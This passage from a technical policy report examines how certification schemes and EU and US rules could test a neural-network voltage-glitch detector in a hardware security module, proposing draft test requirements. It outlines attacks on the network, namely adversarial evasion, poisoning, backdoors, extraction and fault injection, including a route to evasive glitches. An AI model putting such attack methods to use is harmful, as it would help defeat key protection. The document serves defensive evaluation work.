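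Most hardware modules are critical products. Annex IV lists "hardware devices with security boxes", which include hardware security modules and payment terminals. It also lists smart cards and similar devices, including secure elements, the small protected chips that hold keys in phones and other equipment. Biometric readers are in the lower, "important" class, so a vendor of security keys would have to work out which description fits its product's main function. A software library such as the Go module would normally be an ordinary product.

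The Commission can make a European cybersecurity certificate compulsory for a category of critical products. Where it hasn't, the vendor can choose among several procedures that all involve an outside body:

- An approved body examines the design and a specimen of the product, and the vendor then checks that production matches it.
- An approved body audits and supervises the vendor's whole quality system.
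- The vendor obtains a European certificate with an assurance level of at least "substantial".

The certificate may well be the closest thing in EU law to a measurable test of the voltage network. The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, uses the attack potential scores described earlier, while the other two procedures don't require a score. At the "substantial" level, a product must resist attackers with Basic attack potential, so the invented module would just pass with its score of 16 on the smart-card table. A "high" certificate requires resistance to at least Enhanced-Basic potential, or 21 points, and the module would fail even if individual calibration raised its score to 20. However, the evaluators would score the easiest attack on the whole module, so the result wouldn't necessarily show how good the network was.

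The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements are general, but several would affect a learned component. For example, products must protect the availability of their essential functions, including against denial-of-service attacks. A vendor would therefore find it hard to ignore an attack that deliberately triggers the alarm to erase the keys, even though it is debatable whether this would count as a compromise under ISO/IEC 19790.

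Vendors also mustn't put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A published glitch that gets past the voltage network and exposes a key would presumably count, so the vendor would have to fix the network before selling more modules. During a support period, normally at least five years, the vendor must also deal with vulnerabilities in modules it has already sold. This partly solves the problem that an attack potential score can fall after the evaluation. But a retrained network would need revalidation under FIPS 140-3, and the Intel module mentioned earlier waited 250 days for a reviewer. The vendor might have to choose between selling an update without a current FIPS certificate and leaving customers with a known weakness.

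Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. A vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. This duty may be hard to trigger for the voltage network, because a module has no record of a glitch it misses.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The vendor still has to satisfy the parts on accuracy and robustness. Because evasion comes under cybersecurity, a vendor could meet its duty on adversarial examples through an assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act. According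 to a recital, vendors of these products should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessment, but the security requirements themselves don't mention either, so whether anyone tries to fool the network depends on the assessor.

### US procurement rules

In the United States, vendors face legal pressure mainly through procurement. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, and the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 removed their power to waive this requirement. Contractors often face the same requirement. A standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to follow NIST's SP 800-171, whose second revision calls for FIPS-validated cryptography to protect the confidentiality of controlled government information.

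These procurement rules make the certificate valuable but don't add any tests to it. An agency checks that the module's certificate is current and that the agency uses the module as the security policy describes. If the validation programme accepts a learned component on documentation alone, the rules give the buyer no reason to ask for more.

The White House's budget office issued separate rules on buying AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-22. They mainly address competition between suppliers, AI performance and AI risk management. Their definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A hardware security module is more specialised than a word processor, so an agency could argue either way about whether the rules cover one that contains AI. An agency could also require adversarial testing in its contracts, which may be the quickest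 way for a large buyer to get such a test.

### How the medical device sector did it

The medical device sector is an example of adding AI guidance to an existing approval process. In the United States, makers of connected devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of the devices' cybersecurity since 2023. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published CR515, its guidance for devices with machine learning. According to AAMI (2026), it covers threats at stages from data collection to maintenance. The FDA had added CR515 to its database of recognised standards by March 2026, so device makers can refer to it when applying for approval.

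AAMI made CR515 a consensus report because a full standard would have taken longer. Consensus reports are less formal, and AAMI uses them for short, practical guidance on narrow subjects. AAMI didn't mention any pass marks in its announcement.

The validation programme could issue guidance just as quickly, but guidance without a test would probably achieve less than the FDA's. FDA reviewers judge each device's evidence and can ask the maker for more, whereas a laboratory validating a module has little reason to go beyond the fixed list of requirements. If the guidance only advised vendors to consider evasion, a vendor could easily respond by adding a paragraph to its documentation and doing nothing else.

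### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Reaches the module | Names adversarial attacks | Sets a measurable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 26160 (early draft) | Only in a Common Criteria evaluation | Wording not yet public | Not by itself; ISO/IEC 25959 would supply the scores |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, if a contract or law refers to it | Yes | No; it requires testing but gives no pass mark |
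| ITU-T X.2211 (not yet approved) | Only if a government or contract adopts it | Covers threats across the AI life cycle | None in its published summary |
| ITU-T X.seg-AI (due 2028) | Only if a government or contract adopts it | Not settled | Plans indicators and methods |
| Megas and colleagues' Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Indirectly, through the organisation that uses it | Covers AI security risks in general | No; it is risk-management guidance |
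| NIST control overlays (outline) | Indirectly, through the organisation that uses it | Yes, through NIST's classification of attacks | No pass mark in the examples |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Rarely, because most modules seem to be outside the high-risk class | Yes | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, and most hardware modules are critical products | Only in a recital on high-risk AI | Only through a certificate such as EUCC |
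| US rules on validated modules | Yes | No | Only the existing FIPS 140-3 tests |
| AAMI CR515 | No, medical devices only | Covers threats specific to machine learning | None in AAMI's announcement |

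## What would the test requirements say?

Existing laws and AI standards set no pass marks for the voltage network, so a validation authority would have to write its own requirements. The table outlines a test for each kind of attack. It assumes a Level 3 module like the invented one, which relies on the network because nothing else in it responds to a voltage disturbance.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Vendor supplies | Laboratory does | Module passes if | What the test can't show |
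|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The power supply of his own module, then of a stolen one | Parameters, samples that report the score, and justified limits on possible glitches | Tries random glitches, then has two testers run an adaptive search | The easiest successful attack scores at least 16 points | That a better search would also fail |
| Forced false alarms | The power supply, or ordinary requests | A proof that no window in the normal voltage range sets off the alarm | Applies ordinary supply disturbances and awkward sequences of requests | It never erases its keys | That a customer's power supply behaves like the test supply |
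| Poisoning and backdoors | Training data, training code or random numbers | Recordings, code and records of where the data came from | Retrains the network with its own random seed | It uses the retrained network, which also passes the evasion test | That the recordings are clean |
| Extraction | A module he can query and measure | A list of every output | Tries to recover any values unique to one module | The testers recover none of them within the agreed time | That longer measurement would also fail |
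| Data leakage | The network's parameters or scores | A log showing that every training recording used a throwaway key | Compares scores under fixed and random keys with a t-test | $t$ stays between −4.5 and 4.5 | That there is no smaller leak |
| Faults in the parameters | A laser or glitch generator | The memory layout and the method of checking it | Simulates a flip of each of the 8,456 bits, then aims at the dangerous ones | It detects every dangerous flip before a faulty signature leaves | What several flips at once would do |

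The pass mark for forced false alarms covers only normal operation and ordinary disturbances. Anyone who can lower the supply voltage to 1.0 volts could make a conventional module erase its keys too. The extraction test leaves out the network's parameters because the other tests already assume the attacker knows them.

The laboratory should retrain the network first. If it ran the evasion test on the vendor's network and then replaced that network with its own, it would have to repeat the test.

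### What each security level would require

The table describes Level 3. The other levels could vary the attacker's resources and the amount of evidence:

- At Level 1, the tester attacks the component only through the module's ordinary interfaces, with published methods and 300 random trials for each kind of attack. No misses in 300 trials supports a miss rate of at most 1%. The vendor supplies enough records for an exact rerun of the training.
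- At Level 2, the laboratory also retrains the component with its own seed, and one tester spends a week on an adaptive search.
- Level 3 adds physical attacks, the special samples and the minimum of 16 points.
- At Level 4, the minimum rises to 21 points. The vendor has to explain from the chip's physics which glitches can do harm, and prove that the network flags all of them. A second laboratory makes the training recordings.

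The minimums of 16 and 21 points match those in the EU's Common Criteria scheme for "substantial" and "high" certificates, so one set of attacks might serve for both schemes. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 is drafting ISO/IEC 26245 on this kind of reuse.

A minimum score could have a perverse effect at Level 3. The present rules don't require a Level 3 module to detect fast glitches. A module with no glitch detector, which scores 12 by the earlier estimate, could therefore pass while one whose added network raises its score to 15 fails. The minimum should apply only if the network replaces a conventional protection or the vendor claims credit for it in the security policy.

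### A draft requirement for missed glitches

The two draft requirements in this section are illustrations written in the format of ISO/IEC 24759. No standards body has proposed them, and the X in each number marks the requirement as invented.

- AS-X1 (assertion): If a Level 3 module relies on a learned component to detect voltage glitches, every attack that obtains a faulty signature from the module scores at least 16 points on the smart-card scale.
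- VE-X1.01 (vendor evidence): The vendor supplies the parameters, the training recordings and all the code that trains or runs the network.
- VE-X1.02: The vendor supplies 40 circuit boards with the production chip and firmware that reports every score but never erases keys. It also supplies three unmodified modules.
- VE-X1.03: The vendor states the depth, length and timing of the glitches that can reach the chip, and gives measurements to justify these limits.
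- TE-X1.01 (test evidence): The tester applies random glitches to the boards and collects 10,000 that cause a faulty signature, 250 on each board. The module fails if the network misses more than six of them, or more than two on any one board.
- TE-X1.02: Two testers who know the whole design each spend two weeks searching for a glitch that causes a faulty signature and doesn't set off the alarm in time.
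- TE-X1.03: A third person follows the instructions for each successful glitch, including any from TE-X1.01, on an unmodified module. The tester adds up the points for the attack, and the module fails if the total is below 16.
- TE-X1.04: The tester runs a verifier to confirm that any reading below 1.08 volts or above 1.32 sets off the alarm.

The limit of six misses follows from the attack potential score. On the earlier assumptions, an expert who finds a glitch in under a week has an attack worth 15 points, and one who needs longer has an attack worth 16. At ten seconds a trial, a week is 60,480 trials. Let $h$ be the share of random glitches that cause a faulty signature, and $m$ the share of those that the network misses. A thief who tries glitches at random needs $1/(hm)$ trials on average, so the module should satisfy

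$$\frac{1}{hm} \ge 60{,}480$$

In trials by Gambra and colleagues, 1.35% of glitches gave a useful wrong result. If the same rate applied here, $m$ could be at most 0.12%. Six misses in 10,000 trials support that limit with 95% confidence.

A network that meets the limit can still fail the test by chance. The invented network misses 0.1% of recorded fault attempts, which is within the limit, but a network with that true miss rate would pass TE-X1.01 only about one time in eight. A network with a true miss rate of 0.04% would pass nearly nine times in ten. To make a pass likely, the vendor would have to improve the network or pay for a larger sample.

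The trials themselves would not take very long. If 1.35% of attempts produce a harmful glitch, collecting 10,000 harmful glitches takes about 740,000 attempts. The special boards never erase their keys, so each attempt might take a second. At that rate, one glitching station would finish in under nine days.

The calculation assumes a thief who picks glitches at random from the whole range. If the vendor uses a chip that anyone can buy, the thief could first find the harmful glitches on a bare chip with no alarm and then try only those on a module. At a miss rate of 0.12%, he would probably finish within a day, for a total of 14 points. In that case, even one miss in TE-X1.01 would fail the module if the glitch worked reliably.

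### A draft requirement for false erasures

- AS-X2 (assertion): A healthy module that suffers no more than 100 ordinary supply disturbances a year erases its keys by mistake at most once in ten years.
- VE-X2.01 (vendor evidence): The vendor supplies a proof that no window with all its readings between 1.15 and 1.25 volts sets off the alarm.
- VE-X2.02: The vendor supplies measurements showing that the voltage on the chip stays in this range during every service, unless something disturbs the supply.
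- TE-X2.01 (test evidence): The tester checks the proof with a second verifier.
- TE-X2.02: The tester applies 3,000 disturbances to the power inlets of ten modules, at low, normal and high temperatures. They include the surges, bursts and short dips that the IEC 61000-4 standards use to test electrical equipment. Any erasure fails the module.
- TE-X2.03: For 24 hours, the tester sends requests chosen to make the chip's power use as uneven as possible. Any erasure fails the module.

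If none of the 3,000 disturbances causes an erasure, the chance of an erasure per disturbance is at most about 0.1%, by the $3/n$ rule. With $N$ disturbances a year and probability $p$ of an erasure each time, the expected number of erasures is

$$Np \le 100 \times 0.001 = 0.1 \text{ per year}$$

This is one false alarm in ten years. At ten seconds per disturbance, the test takes a little over eight hours, whereas a direct test would require 30 years of alarm-free operation. But the result depends on the proof, on the assumed 100 disturbances a year and on how closely the test disturbances resemble real ones. A module next to welding equipment might experience 100 disturbances in a day, so the vendor should publish the assumed number in the security policy.

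### A network that can only add alarms

Much of this testing becomes unnecessary if the vendor keeps the written voltage limits and connects the network so that it can only add alarms. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the written limits raise an alarm on window $x$ and 0 if they don't, and let $f(x)$ be the network's decision in the same form. The module's decision is

$$a(x) = \max(c(x),\, f(x))$$

For $a(x)$ to be 0, $c(x)$ has to be 0 as well. The module can therefore miss only glitches that the written limits would have missed anyway:

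$$\{x : a(x) = 0\} \subseteq \{x : c(x) = 0\}$$

This holds for any network. Even if a thief finds a perfect evasive glitch, a supplier has planted a backdoor, or a laser has set every parameter to zero, the module still detects glitches as well as a conventional one. The laboratory can establish this without searching for evasive glitches or backdoors.

It does have to check that the network can't interfere with the written limits. One way is to replace the network with three dummy programs: the first never raises an alarm, the second always does, and the third gets stuck and never answers. The tester repeats the ordinary voltage tests with the first and third, and confirms that the written limits still erase the keys just as quickly. The third might reveal, for example, that the limits share a processor with the network and have to wait for it to finish. The second shows how much harm a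 constant false alarm can do.

The laboratory also has to check the limits. A vendor might widen them from 1.08–1.32 volts to 1.00–1.40 volts because the network seems to cover the added range. The network could still only add alarms, but the module would be less protected than the conventional one whenever the network failed. The limits should be the ones the vendor would need without the network.

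False alarms are still a problem, because the module raises one whenever either detector does. If $r_c$ and $r_f$ are the two rates of false alarms, the combined rate $r_a$ satisfies

$$\max(r_c, r_f) \le r_a \le r_c + r_f$$

AS-X2 therefore still applies if the network can erase keys. The vendor could avoid most of AS-X2 by letting only the written limits erase keys and giving the network the weaker response suggested earlier, holding back a signature and computing it again. An attacker who could trigger the alarm constantly might still stop the module from signing at all.

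Leakage also remains a problem, because an outsider who can see how often the module recomputes a signature may learn something about the keys. The laboratory would still need to run the t-test on both the delays and the scores.

The same idea works for other components. A fingerprint matcher could refuse access but never grant it without a correct PIN, so a thief with a rubber finger would still need the PIN. A model that monitors key use could hold a request for approval but never allow one that the ordinary access rules forbid. But many buyers want a fingerprint reader so they don't have to type a PIN, and a matcher that grants access by itself needs the full evasion test.

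A vendor could go further and run the network on a server outside the module's boundary. The table compares the three designs.

| | Network replaces the written limits | Network inside, can only add alarms | Network on an outside server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a missed glitch | Nothing else may respond | Same protection as a conventional module | Same protection as a conventional module |
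| Effect of a false alarm | Erased keys | A short delay, if the vendor chooses the weaker response | Depends on which commands the server may send |
| Leakage | Needs testing | Needs testing | Probably worse, because the sensor readings leave the module |
| Response to a fast glitch | Possible in time | Possible in time | Often too late, and a thief can unplug the cable |
| After retraining | Revalidation with a new evasion test | Revalidation with fewer tests | No revalidation |

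The outside server suits slow jobs such as watching the request log, where a delay of a few seconds does little harm and frequent retraining is useful. The design that can only add alarms is better for glitches. Its drawback for the vendor is that the certificate does not list the network as a protection against fault injection. If the vendor wants it listed, AS-X1 applies again.

### What counts as a change to a model?

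A vendor will eventually want to retrain the network, perhaps because someone has published a glitch that gets past it. NIST's management manual has twelve categories of submission, starting with updates as minor as a vendor's new contact details. Four of them could apply to a retrained network:

- A non-security-relevant change affects nothing that the standard treats as security. This could fit a network that only writes to a log.
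- An update changes some security-relevant items, but less than 30% of them.
- A CVE submission fixes a vulnerability from the public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.
- A full submission covers everything else.

The 30% rule is awkward for a learned component because the percentage depends on how the network is counted and doesn't measure how differently it behaves after retraining. NIST counts changes separately for algorithms, sensitive security parameters, services, self-tests and security states, and none of the five may go over the limit. In a module with 20 keys and similar values, if the network counts as one more sensitive parameter, retraining changes one item in 21, or 5%. If each of the network's 1,057 numbers counts, retraining changes 98%. If they all count as firmware, retraining changes none of the sensitive parameters.

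The CVE category is meant to be quick, and the vendor doesn't have to meet most guidance issued since the original submission. But the laboratory must confirm that the security-relevant changes only correct the vulnerability. Retraining can change every parameter, and the new network may miss glitches that the old one caught. The laboratory could use a verifier to prove that, within stated limits, the new network flags every window that the old one flagged. Without that proof, it would have to repeat at least the random trials and replay every glitch that had ever worked.

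A validation authority could treat the possible changes to a network as follows:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new threshold | Rescore the existing recordings, then repeat TE-X1.01 and TE-X2.02 |
| New parameters, same design | All of AS-X1 and AS-X2, with the adaptive search cut to one tester for one week |
| Same parameters, different chip or arithmetic | Compare the outputs bit for bit, then repeat TE-X1.01 on the new hardware |
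| A new sensor, input or network design | Everything |

NIST's manual supports some of this. For example, if a new version compiles to different binaries for different products, the laboratory must test each one. A vendor that switches laboratories must also give the new laboratory the earlier physical test report, so that the laboratory can tell whether a change affects those tests. NIST's examples of such changes include "firmware that controls the physical response logic", which would describe the voltage network well. The new laboratory would also need the training recordings.

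### How long a retrained network might wait

The encryption library OpenSSL shows how long validation can take. Version 3.5, which added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, was released on 8 April 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). In October, OpenSSL announced that it and its laboratory had submitted version 3.5.4 for validation, leaving only the government's review and the certificate (OpenSSL, 2025). According to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026), the certificate followed in November 2026, about 19 months after the release and about 13 months after the submission.

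The certificate covers version 3.5.9, so the code evidently changed in the meantime. Customers may have to wait longer, because vendors that build OpenSSL into their products have to package and test the validated version. Validation of an earlier version, 3.1.2, took even longer, from 2022 to March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025).

OpenSSL 3.5 is an imperfect comparison because it was a large release with new algorithms, while a retrained network with the same design is a small change. But OpenSSL is software and doesn't need glitch tests. Much of the delay is also unrelated to a module's size. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a review starts only once the laboratory has paid NIST's fee and staff are available.

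If someone published a working glitch and the retrained network waited 13 months for review, thieves could use the glitch all that time on modules whose owners had to stay with the validated version. The owners might also lose their certificate, because NIST normally removes the old version from it when a vendor makes a CVE submission. NIST may make an exception if instructions in the security policy, such as keeping the module in a locked room, can contain the problem.

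### Drift after deployment

A network can also get worse when its sensors age, as in the heating experiment by Cetin and colleagues. The vendor would have made no change to revalidate.

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 20540 (2025) covers tests of modules after deployment. Field testers check whether the owner has installed and configured the module correctly, whether it operates correctly, and whether it still has vulnerabilities. The 2025 edition adds security requirements for backdoors in components and for the supply chain. It also mentions AI, but as part of the environment in which a module works.

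A field tester can hardly inject glitches into a module that is signing payments for a bank. If the module records how far its sensor's readings have drifted since it left the factory, the tester could read that record. The vendor could also recall and replace ten modules a year, and send the old ones to the laboratory to be tested with 1,000 harmful glitches each. If they missed noticeably more glitches than new modules do, the vendor would know it had to retrain the network.

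Some vendors might prefer a network that adjusts itself as the chip ages. The laboratory can't test every state it might reach, but it can test a limited adjustment. Suppose the module may only add a correction to each reading, of up to 20 steps in either direction. The laboratory could run its tests with the largest positive and negative corrections and a few in between. A verifier could cover every value in the range.

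### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve changes to AI in medical devices in advance. Since December 2022, the law has let a company include a predetermined change control plan when it applies for approval of a device. For devices with AI, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

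None of NIST's twelve categories works this way. A plan for the voltage network might allow the vendor to retrain it on new recordings from the same type of chip, but not to change its design, sensor or response. The plan would set the pass marks for AS-X1 and AS-X2 in advance. An accredited laboratory would run the tests after each retraining, and the vendor could ship the new network as soon as it passed. The validation authority could inspect the results later. This might cut a 13-month wait to a few weeks.

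The plan would have to limit the number of attempts. A network whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing the random trials. If the vendor retrained it 20 times without improving it, the chance that at least one version passed would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The vendor should therefore register each attempt before the test and report the failures. The plan should also specify the sources of new recordings, because a poisoner could otherwise get a bad network into customers' modules without a government review. Finally, the FDA's method relies on tests that the company knows in advance, but a plan for the voltage network would also need an adaptive search, whose steps can't be written down beforehand.

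### Cost and the skills of laboratories

The full set of tests for the invented module would be expensive, at roughly 11 person-weeks. Retraining and formal verification might together take one week, the random trials two, the adaptive search four, scoring one, false alarms one, and the other attacks two. ENISA suggests about three person-months for an entire new chip, and this network has only 1,057 parameters. Some vendors would leave the network out, and their customers might lose a useful protection.

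Testing the design that can only add alarms would take perhaps three person-weeks, for the dummy programs, false alarms and leakage. This is the best answer to the objection about cost, because a vendor pays for the full search only if it wants credit for the result or has removed the conventional protection. Reusing evidence would also help. NIST added guidance on reusing physical security test evidence in September 2025, though its log gives only the title. NIST's automation project is supposed to support repeated tests as vendors change their code, but according to Lawlor it was still a pilot in October 2025.

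It is less clear who would do the work. NIST's manual suggests tools for physical testing, including craft knives, dentists' picks, a hammer, an oscilloscope and a variable power supply. The list has no glitch generator and no software for attacking neural networks. These tools are only examples, and laboratories may choose others, but the list gives an idea of the work most module testers do.

ISO/IEC 19896 sets competence requirements for testers. Part 2 covers people who test modules under ISO/IEC 19790, and Part 3 covers Common Criteria evaluators, who already carry out and score attacks. For AS-X1, a laboratory could hire people with a Common Criteria background or share the work with a Common Criteria laboratory. Someone would also need to know machine learning, and a validation authority shouldn't assume that either group does.

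A practical examination would be better evidence than a list of courses. The authority could send each laboratory 20 networks with planted blind spots, as suggested earlier, and accredit it if it found at least 16. A laboratory that finds 90% of these blind spots on average would pass about 96% of the time, and one that finds 60% would pass about 5% of the time. The authority would need new networks for each round, since laboratories would learn from the old ones.

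### New attacks and false assurance

A FIPS certificate normally lasts five years. OpenSSL 3.1.2's certificate, for instance, ends in March 2030. Attacks can become much easier in that time, so a five-year claim of resistance would be hard to defend.

The programme already has some ways to deal with this. NIST issues two-year interim certificates as a temporary way to shorten its queue, and it could set a similar limit for any credit given to a learned component. A vendor can also use the update category to extend the certificate of an unchanged module, if the module meets all current guidance. If that guidance included a new adaptive search, the laboratory would attack the old network with current tools each time the vendor asked for an extension.

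In the meantime, customers need to know about new attacks. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider*, a page about vulnerabilities in the validated software, lists the library's certificates and their end dates. A module vendor could keep a similar page for its network, listing every published glitch, the versions it works on and the points for repeating it.

The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. A buyer may read too much into the test result, as with current certificates, and keep the module in a less secure place. Even the design that can only add alarms doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee applies only when the two modules being compared are in the same room.

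The security policy can help by describing the testing. Instead of "resistant to fault injection", it could read: "Two testers searched for two weeks and found no attack rated below 16 points. They did not test laser or electromagnetic attacks." This would give buyers more information than the current rules require. But some buyers will look only for a certificate number. Even for ordinary encryption, Hurst advises buyers to check more than that, including whether the certificate covers the operation they need, whether the laboratory tested their operating environment, and which copy of the library their product uses. Buyers who skip those checks are unlikely to read how a neural network was tested.
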